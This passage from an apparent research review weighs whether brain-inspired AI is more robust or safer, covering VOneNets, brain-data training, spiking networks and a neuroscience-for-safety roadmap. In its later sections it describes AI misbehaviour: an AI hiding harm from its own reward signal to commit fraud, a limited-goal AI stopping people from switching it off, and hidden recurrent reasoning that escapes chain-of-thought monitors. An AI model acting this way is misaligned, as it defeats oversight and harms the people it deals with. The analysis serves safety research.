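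EWC fails on the harder version because the network never sees digits from different pairs together, and protecting the weights for each pair doesn't teach it to tell those digits apart. Replay mixes digits from earlier pairs into the training data, so the network can learn to distinguish them from new ones. Replay also works for language models. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model further on new text worked about as well as retraining it on all the data, provided they mixed in some old data and adjusted the learning rate.

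Replay also has a parallel in the sleeping brain, so an engineer can't choose between it and EWC based on a link to neuroscience. EWC still has a practical advantage when a developer can't keep the old data, as may happen with medical records, because it stores only two extra numbers for each weight.

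## Robustness tests of brain-inspired vision and spiking networks

People recognise objects through noise and blur that make image classifiers fail, so some researchers expect brain-like networks to be more robust than standard ones. They test networks on several kinds of difficult input:

- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network err. In the most common test, no pixel may change by more than a limit ε. With ε = 8/255, a pixel with a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255 must stay between 92 and 108, and people often can't see the difference.
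- An image corruption is an ordinary fault, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression.
- A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and what the system meets in use, as when drones with liquid networks flew in unfamiliar surroundings.

All of these matter for safety because an attacker may search for a change that makes a system fail, a car's camera will eventually have to work in fog, and developers can't collect training data from every place a robot might work. But robustness doesn't ensure that a system's goal is safe. A delivery robot that recognises every object in fog can still hurt people if its training rewarded only speed.

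### A model of visual cortex in front of a standard network

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) compared 30 image classifiers with recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques. Networks that better predicted the recordings also tended to keep more of their accuracy under weak adversarial changes (correlation 0.85). To test whether V1-like processing causes robustness, the team built VOneNets, in which a fixed model of V1 replaces the first block of a standard network.

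The V1 model applies 512 Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of a particular width and orientation. The team drew the filters' properties from distributions measured in monkeys. Half the filters feed "simple cells", which apply a ReLU, and half feed "complex cells", which respond to stripes anywhere within a small patch. The model then adds noise to each unit, with a variance equal to the unit's activity, because the spike counts of real neurons vary by about that much. Training adjusts only the later layers.

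The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs that each network classified correctly. Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

| Network | Clean | Adversarial | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ResNet-50) | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| Training on noisy and restyled images | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 |
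| VOneNet | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |

VOneNet had the highest average accuracy over adversarial and corrupted images, 45.6% against 42.3% for adversarial training. The average slightly overstates its robustness, since it gained only 1.2 points on corrupted images and a specialised method beat it in each category. Its main strength was that it nearly matched adversarial training on adversarial images while staying 9 points more accurate on clean ones, without the extra computation that adversarial training requires.

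Removing the noise eliminated 30.6 of the 34.7 points that VOneNet had gained on adversarial images. But adding noise to a standard network produced less than half of VOneNet's overall improvement. The noise also did more than interfere with the test, because over half of the gain on adversarial images remained when the team switched it off only after training.

The monkey measurements contributed much less to robustness. Sampling the filters' properties evenly from the biological range, instead of from the measured distributions, made no clear difference on adversarial images and lowered accuracy on corrupted ones by 1.1 points. VOneNets with and without noise also matched the V1 recordings about equally well, although their robustness differed greatly.

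The original correlation may arise partly because robustness makes networks more like V1. Adversarial training uses no biological data, yet Dapello and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks predicted V1 responses better than any of the other classifiers they compared. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also links greater robustness to a closer match with V1.

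### Larger changes and simpler filters

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, retested the V1 model on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, 8 to 32 times the limits that Dapello and colleagues used. They also replaced the V1 model with wavelets, mathematical filters that need no animal data, followed by plain random noise. PGD is a common test that follows the network's gradient, and AutoAttack is a set of several tests.

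| Network | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model with neuronal noise | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| Wavelets with plain noise | 46.1 | 24.8 | 39.9 |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.4 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial training | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

Both noisy networks scored much higher on AutoAttack, which should be the harder test, probably because their randomness interfered with the attack. A network can't be more robust than its worst result, so the fairest figures are 9.5% for the V1 model, 24.8% for the wavelets and 26.2% for adversarial training. By this measure, the V1 model did no better than guessing among ten classes. The wavelets nearly matched adversarial training but were 12 points less accurate on clean images.

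The experiment suggests that engineers can get the benefit of V1-like filters from textbook filters and noise, without measurements from monkeys. It doesn't show that V1-like filters are useless, because wavelets resemble Gabor filters in responding to patterns of particular widths and orientations. All the networks tested were small, and the ranking might change with larger ones.

Blurring is an even simpler approach. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* compared two versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier. One had the V1 model in front, and the other blurred the image before each step that shrinks it. The two versions were about equally robust to adversarial changes. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found that adding the V1 model to a network trained on blurred images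 barely changed its results on filtered images.

*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) imitated the retina by blurring images and reducing their colour. Its method scored up to 15 points higher than the V1 model on adversarial images. Engineers can apply it with ordinary image processing.

More detailed models of V1 need the same controls. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* reports that, after training on clean handwritten digits, such a model classified noisy ones much better than convolutional networks did. Dropout didn't help the convolutional networks much, but training them on noisy digits would be a more obvious remedy and a stricter baseline.

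### Training networks to match brain recordings

Another approach keeps the standard design and adds brain data to the training. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed images to mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. They then trained a network to classify images while treating the same pairs of images as similar that the mouse brain did. In simplified form, the loss is

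L = L_task + α Σ (Sᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)²

Here Sᵢⱼ measures how similar the network's responses to images i and j are, Bᵢⱼ is the same measure for the mouse, and α sets the weight given to matching the two. The resulting network classified noisy images better and was harder to fool.

A follow-up paper, *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023), measured the smallest change to an image that would fool each network. The average was 1.34/255 for the standard network and 3.09/255 for the one trained with mouse data. For a different network, monkey data raised the average from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255. These gains are real but small. Given the mean and spread for the mouse-trained network, changes of up to 8/255 would fool it on at least nine images in ten.

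The team suspected that mouse data taught the network to ignore fine detail. To check, they built hybrid images from the coarse structure of one picture and the fine detail of another. On a scale where 1 is the finest detail an image can hold, the standard network followed the coarse picture only when it included detail up to 0.53, while the mouse-trained network needed detail only up to 0.37. This is consistent with mice's poor eyesight. Under the conditions of the experiment, their V1 neurons prefer patterns of about 2.7 cycles per image, compared with 16.3 for monkeys. A network with a fixed blur applied to its input was also more robust than standard ones, although the team didn't compare it directly with the mouse-trained network.

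Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) ran a more direct control in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*. They kept the loss but replaced the mouse's similarities with similarities calculated from the images' pixels and rounded to 1, 0 or −1. This worked about as well as mouse data against random noise and two kinds of adversarial test, and both versions failed a third kind. The mouse recordings therefore appear to have added nothing that the pixels couldn't supply. The tests didn't use the networks' gradients, so they don't show that either version is robust to an attacker who knows the network.

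Data from higher areas of the human brain may be different, in that the robustness they bring isn't explained by which level of detail networks rely on. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined networks trained to match brain scans from seven regions of the human visual system. Robustness rose as the data came from later regions, while random signals and scans matched to the wrong images gave no such benefit. Across the networks, robustness correlated at 0.98 with reliance on a middle band of detail. But networks became less robust when the team pushed them towards that band directly. Pushing them towards coarse detail helped only modestly, even though it changed which detail they relied on far more than the brain data had.

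This is the best evidence here that brain recordings can supply something a simple filter can't. But none of the controls was an adversarially trained network, so the evidence doesn't show that recordings are worth collecting for this purpose.

Monkey data have produced weaker results on image corruptions. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, trained a small network to match recordings from three visual areas at once, using three measures of the match. Over ten runs, training with the best measure improved accuracy significantly on 4 of 19 corruptions, while training with another produced no significant improvement on any.

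They also repeated the training with shuffled recordings. With the measure that had improved nothing, real recordings still did far better than shuffled ones. The shuffled data evidently did harm, so a network can beat a shuffled control without benefiting from brain data. The measure that improved robustness to 4 corruptions passed a stricter test, because the network trained with it beat the standard network on those 4 and its own shuffled version on 9. Matching all three areas increased the time for each pass through the training data from 14 seconds to 77, and that computing time could have gone into training on varied images.

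### Spiking networks and unreliable gradients

According to *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023), claims that spiking networks are inherently resistant to adversarial examples came from experiments with shallow networks and weak tests.

Most adversarial tests use the gradient to find a change to the input that causes an error. For a spiking network, the tester has to use a surrogate gradient, as in training, and a poorly chosen surrogate can point the search in a useless direction. The test can then miss harmful changes, so its score is only an upper bound on the network's robustness. Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly and a test finds harmful changes for 55 of them. The reported robust accuracy is 45%. If a better test finds harmful changes for 80, the figure drops to 20% for the same network.

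*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that testers commonly reuse the surrogate gradient curve from training, which can make a network seem more robust than it is. The paper tests spiking networks with several curves and with a method that needs no gradient.

In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a spiking network without any defence scored only 5.92% on a simple adversarial test with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The paper attributes this to neurons whose voltage lies close to the threshold, because a tiny change in the input can make them fire or stop them from firing. Its defence reduced the number of such neurons by 40% and made the network more robust. Spiking alone evidently gave this network little protection, and the firing threshold may have made it more vulnerable.

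*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports a more favourable case, in which an undefended spiking design, SEW-ResNet, was about as robust as several specialised defences. A similar design, Spiking-ResNet, was not, so spikes alone can't explain the result. The paper attributes SEW-ResNet's robustness to sparse gradients, meaning that few pixels have much influence on the output, and finds that greater robustness came with lower accuracy on clean images. It checked that the robustness wasn't an artefact of misleading gradients, but a test with several curves would be more convincing.

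*MPD-SGR* (2025), which proposes another defence for spiking networks, checked its results against a published list of signs that a robustness test is too weak. For example, a test that takes many steps should find more errors than one that takes a single step, and it did. Passing such checks makes a result more credible but doesn't prove that no stronger test exists.

### Whether larger networks become more brain-like

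Making a network better at recognising objects may not make it more brain-like. At first, classifiers that recognised objects better also predicted activity in the visual cortex better, but in 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that this trend had reversed. They found that as classifiers became more accurate on ImageNet, they became worse at predicting neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, and relied on different parts of the image.

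In 2024, Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions and found that similarity to brain activity levelled off with scale rather than declining, while similarity to human behaviour kept rising. Linsley's team had compared existing networks that differed in many ways besides size, so the plateau is probably the better guide to the effect of scale alone.

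Networks can also resemble the brain without being trained on a demanding task. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) found that networks trained to sort images into as few as eight categories matched human and monkey brain data at least as well as one trained on 1,000. In macaque V1, an untrained network matched best.

A high brain-similarity score is a poor target by itself, because even an untrained network that can't recognise anything can have one. Networks can also keep improving at recognition after their similarity to the brain stops rising, so greater similarity isn't necessary for better accuracy. Similarity could still be useful if it adds robustness that scale doesn't, as guiding networks with human brain scans seems to do. To find out, researchers would have to give brain-guided and adversarially trained networks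 the same computing budget and test both on image changes that neither saw in training.

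## Whether brain-like AI would be safer or more dangerous

A robust system can still have unsafe goals, so the larger question is whether copying the brain would change what an AI system tries to do, or how well people can oversee it. Supporters hope that a machine built like a human would share human motives. Critics worry that a partial copy could be very capable but not care about people, or be hard for them to understand. Most of these arguments concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities about as broad as a person's, so experiments on small networks can test them only indirectly.

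### The NeuroAI safety roadmap

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, set out a detailed case that neuroscience could make AI safer. The lead author works for a foundation that funds neuroscience, but the roadmap is frank about the obstacles. It uses a framework from DeepMind that divides technical safety into three parts. Suppose someone tells a household robot to clean the kitchen:

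- Specification is about whether the robot's goal matches what the person meant. If its reward depends on how little dirt its camera sees, it might push the rubbish behind the fridge.
- Robustness is about whether it stays safe when something unfamiliar happens, such as steam clouding its camera.
- Assurance is about whether people can check what the robot is doing and notice if something is wrong.

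The roadmap assesses eight proposals. Seven would build some feature of brains or their evolution into AI:

| Proposal | Intended benefit | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Copy sensory systems, using networks that predict neurons' responses | Robustness | Measuring how neurons respond to adversarial images |
| Train a model of a whole animal or person on brain activity and behaviour | All three, by simulating a mind | Unclear whether such data steer a model towards safe behaviour |
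| Simulate a brain in biophysical detail | All three, by simulating a mind | Missing data on wiring, physiology and learning rules |
| Build modular models of human thinking | All three, especially assurance | Need for large behavioural datasets, computing power and new programming languages |
| Train AI on human brain recordings | Specification and robustness | Noisy recordings, and cheaper behavioural data |
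| Train AI in stages modelled on evolution | Specification | Designing and testing the sequence of tasks |
| Infer the brain's loss and reward functions | Specification | Different loss functions predict brain activity equally well |

The remaining proposal is to interpret AI systems with neuroscientists' methods, such as silencing a unit and observing what changes. These methods work on any network, so their success would be a reason to fund neuroscience but not to build brain-like AI.

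More funding might not remove some of the obstacles in the table. Mineault and colleagues describe a study that compared a language model trained to predict the next word with one trained to translate German into English. The two predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well, so the recordings couldn't show which goal, if either, the brain pursues. Vision models' scores on Brain-Score, a set of tests that compare artificial networks with brain recordings, have also barely risen in six years.

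Cost is an obstacle to training AI on brain recordings. People convey about 39 bits per second when they speak, and Mineault and colleagues use 10 bits per second as a benchmark for behaviour in general. The best system they list for decoding speech from electrodes in the brain reaches 13 bits per second. Decoding text from brain scans reaches about 7, and spelling with ordinary scalp electrodes about 1. It is usually cheaper to ask people what they think or watch what they do. Brain data would be most useful for things that people can't or won't report, such as hidden motives, but in those cases researchers would also struggle to check what the signal means.

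The team also ran a simulation, with an adversarially trained network in place of the brain, to test whether copying a robust system's internal activity makes another network robust. On their smallest dataset, a second network that learned only from labels was 45% accurate on adversarial inputs. Matching the first network's internal activity raised this to 62%, but adversarial training raised it to 68%, and combining the two methods added at most one point to that. Real brain recordings are much noisier than the activity in this simulation, and in a similar simulation with photographs, enough noise eliminated the benefit.

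### Evidence on alignment

Robustness is easier to test than alignment, which in AI safety means that a system's goals match what people want. The roadmap cites one experiment that comes close to testing alignment, in which researchers fine-tuned language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions and found no effect. Mineault and colleagues suggest that the dataset was too small, and acknowledge that they have yet to see a clear demonstration that training on brain data helps with a problem directly relevant to safety. The experiments on worm circuits, liquid networks, spiking chips and HRM don't provide one, because they measured performance, energy use or robustness.

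Foresight Institute, which funds work in this area, says in its call for proposals that neuroscience-informed models "already show benefits for robustness and alignment" but names no experiment. Part of the confusion may come from the word "alignment", since neuroscientists often call a network "aligned" if its activity resembles the brain's, whatever its goals. A relevant experiment would compare how often two equally capable systems, only one of them trained with brain data, exploit a flaw in the reward.

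### Whether human motives would make a machine safe

The main argument for alignment starts from people's social motives. Most people care about others to some degree, and Foresight Institute calls the brain the only working example of general intelligence that stays aligned with human values. Mineault and colleagues apply this idea to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity to make more paperclips. An AI with human-like concern for others would want to avoid causing such suffering. It might also have homeostatic drives, which weaken once they are satisfied, as thirst does. A simple reward of this kind is

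r = |h* − h| − |h* − h′|

where h* is the desired amount of something, h is the amount before an action and h′ is the amount after it. If the target is 100 paperclips, going from 90 to 100 earns a reward of 10, and going from 100 to 110 costs 10. The AI then has no reason to turn the planet into paperclips.

An AI with a limited goal might still have reasons to seize power. If it wanted only 100 paperclips but couldn't be certain of keeping them, it could gain by guarding them, building spare factories or stopping people from switching it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar problem with limited goals in *Superintelligence* (2014). Some human drives are also never fully satisfied. Mineault and colleagues note that the reward from food never saturates completely, and that money may work the same way.

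Baldi and Segerie make the more basic objection that human intelligence isn't safe, since it has produced wars, genocides and weapons of mass destruction. They describe innate empathy as only the first of several defences, followed by upbringing, explicit moral principles, laws, monitoring by other people and, when all of these fail, police and prisons. A machine with human motives would presumably need similar outside controls, and they might work less well on it. Baldi and Segerie point out that AI systems can be copied quickly and exactly, and that the copies can share information and work together. Courts and prisons would struggle to deal with a hundred thousand copies of the same offender.

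Mineault and colleagues accept that copying the whole brain would copy its flaws, so they propose copying only useful features, such as robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want). Baldi and Segerie are also hopeful, since evolution's partial success with empathy suggests that engineers could do at least as well. But theory of mind is as useful for deceiving people as for caring for them. To copy only the good features, researchers would need to know which brain mechanisms produce which motives, and they don't yet know this for most social behaviour.

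### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks that this missing knowledge is the main danger. In a talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, he said that brain-like AGI is very likely "for better or worse", and that researchers should in any case prepare for every plausible route to AGI. By "brain-like" he means a system that learns and thinks on similar principles to the brain, whether or not anyone copies its wiring. In *Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026, he explains those principles roughly as follows:

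1. A learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. Early in life its outputs are random and useless.
2. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that the genome has built in. When a dark shape expands overhead, for example, a mouse runs, because the shape may be a bird.
3. The steering subsystem sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem, which gradually learns to do what earns reward.
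4. The learning subsystem builds a model of the world and makes plans with it. The model includes ideas such as debt and exam grades, which the steering subsystem has no direct way to recognise.

Similar learning algorithms can produce very different animals. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a human's rewards high social status.

The last step makes social motives hard to build. The genome can't attach a reward directly to the idea of a friend in trouble, because the cortical neurons that will come to represent that idea aren't fixed in advance. In Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem instead has its own simpler senses, which can respond to cues such as a scream. Nobody has fully explained how these cues lead to guilt or loyalty.

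Byrnes divides the drives that developers might build into an AGI into three groups. Some, such as curiosity, are probably necessary for general intelligence. Others, including the social instincts, are normal in people but not necessary, since some sociopaths are highly capable without them. The third group is drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Developers will have to include the first group and will have commercial reasons to choose from the third, but they will include social instincts only if researchers work out how these instincts function and persuade developers to use them. By default, then, an AGI could learn the way people do but have motives that no person has.

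A small example shows why adding a social drive might not be enough. Suppose an AI can make an honest sale with a profit of 5 or a fraudulent one with a profit of 8, and its reward is

R = p − ch

Here p is the profit, h is 1 if the AI's steering system detects harm and 0 if not, and c is the strength of the AI's aversion to harm. With c = 0, the AI chooses fraud. With c = 6, fraud scores only 2, so it chooses the honest sale. But if it learns to hide the harm from its own steering system, h falls to 0 and fraud scores 8 again. The aversion works only if h tracks real harm, including in situations the designers didn't foresee.

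Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and entrepreneur, similarly divides the brain into two parts but doesn't expect catastrophic accidents. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he argued that dangerous urges come from older parts of the brain, so a machine modelled on the cortex wouldn't have them. Byrnes's account suggests the reply that a learning system needs some drives to become intelligent at all, so developers who leave out the human ones will choose others.

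Byrnes also thinks researchers could learn to build brain-like AGI before they solve this problem. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, he argued that building it requires far less knowledge than understanding the whole brain. He considers it plausible that researchers will learn enough about the learning subsystem within a decade or two, though it could take longer. He therefore prioritizes understanding the innate reward circuits. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he distinguishes two possible goals for designers: "controlled AGI", which would try to do what its supervisors want, and "social-instinct AGI", which would have drives like those behind human kindness. His preprint *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes the safe use of brain-like AGI as an open technical problem.

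The neuroscience behind this argument is plausible but unsettled. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls it a "remarkable synthesis", though its writer was already sympathetic, having proposed a related theory in 2016. Zador expects more built-in structure across the brain, based on his argument about the genome. If human kindness depends partly on innate structure in the cortex, copying the reward circuits alone wouldn't reproduce that kindness.

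It is also uncertain whether AGI will be brain-like in Byrnes's sense. Today's language models first learn to imitate human writing, which gives them some knowledge of human norms before they receive any reward. According to a summary in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes doesn't consider these models AGI and thinks the danger remains despite recent progress. Even if he is wrong about how AGI will be built, part of his argument may apply, because developers now also train language models extensively by reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward could give them harmful goals too.

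### Whether brain-inspired systems are easier to inspect

Supporters also hope that brain-inspired systems will be easier to understand. But the 19-neuron driving controller is easy to understand because it is small, and an ordinary network of that size would also be easy to understand. Even a small biological network can be hard to understand, as the worm's is, and a brain-like AGI would be much larger.

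The roadmap's plan for modular models of human thinking is more promising because it doesn't depend on the system being small. If perception, memory and planning are separate modules with clear connections, engineers can test each one and monitor what passes between them. But two modules that work correctly can still do harm together. For example, a module that accurately predicts what makes people feel guilty, combined with a planner that maximises donations, could manipulate donors. Mineault and colleagues also want to use large neural networks inside the modules, so engineers might be able to read the messages between modules without understanding how each module produced them.

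Baldi and Segerie add that artificial networks may already be easier to interpret than brains, because researchers can control experiments on them much more closely. Making a network more brain-like doesn't change how well researchers can experiment on it.

### Partial copies and faster progress

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that research on brain emulation might produce "neuromorphic AI" first. He used the term for AI that combines some principles from the brain with ordinary engineering, whatever chips it runs on. Scientists trying to emulate a brain would learn how some of its parts work long before they could copy all of it. Engineers could then combine those parts into a powerful system. It wouldn't inherit a particular person's values, as an emulation might, and its designers might not understand it well enough to choose its values.

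Mineault and colleagues recommend copying the brain selectively to avoid this outcome, but their approach depends on researchers understanding what they copy. A company racing its competitors might use a mechanism as soon as it worked, without waiting to understand it.

Events since 2014 have weakened the warning in one respect. Bostrom compared neuromorphic AI partly with systems that people would design from clear principles. The leading systems of 2026 came mostly from engineering, but they are large trained networks whose workings nobody fully understands. Neuromorphic AI might be no harder to understand than these systems, though it could still be poorly understood.

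Neuroscience could also make AI more capable before it makes AI safer. Mineault and colleagues prefer projects that improve safety without greatly increasing capability, but some of their proposals could greatly increase capability too. Zador's section on training in evolutionary stages illustrates the benefit with a search through 20 yes-or-no choices. Trying every combination takes up to 2²⁰, or about a million, attempts. If four correct waypoints divide the search into five parts with four choices each, it takes at most 5 × 2⁴ = 80 attempts. This reduction depends on knowing the right waypoints, and it applies to dangerous abilities as much as to useful ones.

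Zador calls the safety benefit "AI domestication". He argues that people could domesticate dogs because dogs and humans share brain circuits for social life, so an AI that developed through similar stages should be easier to align. But wolves share those circuits too, and dogs became safe companions after people bred them for tameness over many generations. Developers would need an equally good way to select for safe behaviour in AI.

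Byrnes's focus on the steering subsystem would reduce the risk of speeding up AI, since most of the brain's general learning ability lies elsewhere. Some risk would remain, because the steering subsystem also supplies curiosity, which he thinks an AGI will need early in training.

So far, networks that copy mechanisms from brains have seldom outperformed well-tuned standard networks, so there is little sign that such copying has sped up AI much in recent years. Their weaker performance also makes brain-like designs harder to use for safety, because few companies would adopt a weaker design unless they had strong evidence that it was safer or a law required it.

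### Reasoning that people can't read

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can search this text for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model monitoring another model on programming tasks caught far more cheating when given the other model's chain of thought than when given only its actions. HRM produces no such text because it reasons by repeatedly updating lists of numbers.

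The amount of hidden information could be large. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits. An internal state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, about 4,000 times as much. A network may use only a small part of that capacity, but even that could carry plans from one step to the next without them appearing as text.

A monitor that catches some cheating by reading a model's written reasoning is better than none, but the reasoning isn't proof that the model is safe. Baldi and Segerie note that what a model writes often doesn't match how it reached its answer, and that chatbots can deceive strategically.

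Researchers might also learn to decode the hidden states. With HRM, they can already read a proposed answer after every round. In a Sudoku, this shows which digits the network has changed but not why. The reasons would matter much more if the system were planning a business deal or a cyberattack. Decoding tools would have to recover those reasons reliably before they could replace readable text.

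Hidden reasoning also occurs in AI that isn't modeled on the brain. TRM dropped HRM's biological explanation but kept its hidden loop, and an ordinary transformer also does much unseen computation for each token. On long problems, though, a transformer has to pass much of its intermediate work through text, whereas a recurrent network can keep that work in its internal state. This difference is a strong argument against using hidden loops in powerful systems until monitoring improves, but a weaker one against borrowing from biology in general, because a brain-inspired system could still write down its reasoning.

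### Emulating a human brain

A full emulation would avoid the problem of choosing which parts of the brain to copy. Mineault and colleagues summarise Bostrom's three reasons for thinking it might be safer than other routes to AGI, and give objections to each. The first is that people would understand an emulation because it would think like a human, but it might run too fast for them to follow. The second is that it would inherit human values, but it could also inherit aggression and a desire for power. The third is that it would probably arrive slowly and visibly because it needs huge investments in scanning, but early simulations could help to build later ones more quickly. They reply that emulation would only need to be safer than the alternatives.

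Even a safe emulation might only postpone the danger, since people or emulations would probably go on to build other kinds of AI. Let e be the risk of catastrophe from emulation, a the risk from building advanced AI directly, and a′ the risk from building it later with the help of emulations. Emulation first is safer if

1 − (1 − e)(1 − a′) < a

With invented values of a = 20%, a′ = 10% and e = 8%, the total risk is 1 − 0.92 × 0.90 = 17.2%, so emulation lowers the risk. If e is 12%, the total is 20.8%, so emulation raises it.

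Bostrom's warning makes the comparison harder. Suppose e is 8% again, but research on emulation might instead produce neuromorphic AI with a risk of 30%. Supporting the research then lowers total risk only if the chance of producing neuromorphic AI is below about 22%, because 0.22 × 30% + 0.78 × 17.2% ≈ 20%. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but even a modest chance of producing neuromorphic AI can cancel the benefit of supporting the research.

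Human emulation seems very unlikely to arrive before other forms of advanced AI, given that researchers have not finished emulating a worm. Mineault and colleagues estimate that mapping one human brain with electron microscopes would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion today. They think new optical methods could reduce this to less than $1 billion within ten years, but costs would have to fall at least 20,000-fold. The map would also have many of the same gaps as the worm's. Participants in a workshop they cite judged emulation to be potentially neuroscience's most useful contribution to AI safety, but also its least feasible. For emulation to come first, governments would probably have to delay other advanced AI for a long time.

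Foresight Institute wants to fund "lo-fi" emulations, a cheaper kind that would reproduce how people think without copying the brain's full structure. These give up some of the supposed safety benefit, because they might behave much like a person in ordinary tests but differently in rare situations. If a lo-fi emulation makes an inhuman choice once in every 10,000 decisions, a test of 1,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. It could also be close to the neuromorphic AI that Bostrom warned about, because it would combine partial knowledge of the brain with ordinary machine learning.

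An accurate emulation also raises a moral problem. If it thinks and feels as the original person did, it might suffer, and researchers might create and delete many damaged versions before one worked. Anders Sandberg, who wrote an early roadmap for emulation with Bostrom, proposed in 2014 that researchers should assume an emulation has the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. This would limit how developers could control it. Baldi and Segerie compare an AI's confinement with imprisonment and a kill switch with the death penalty. Used on an emulated person, these controls might actually imprison or kill someone who had done nothing wrong.
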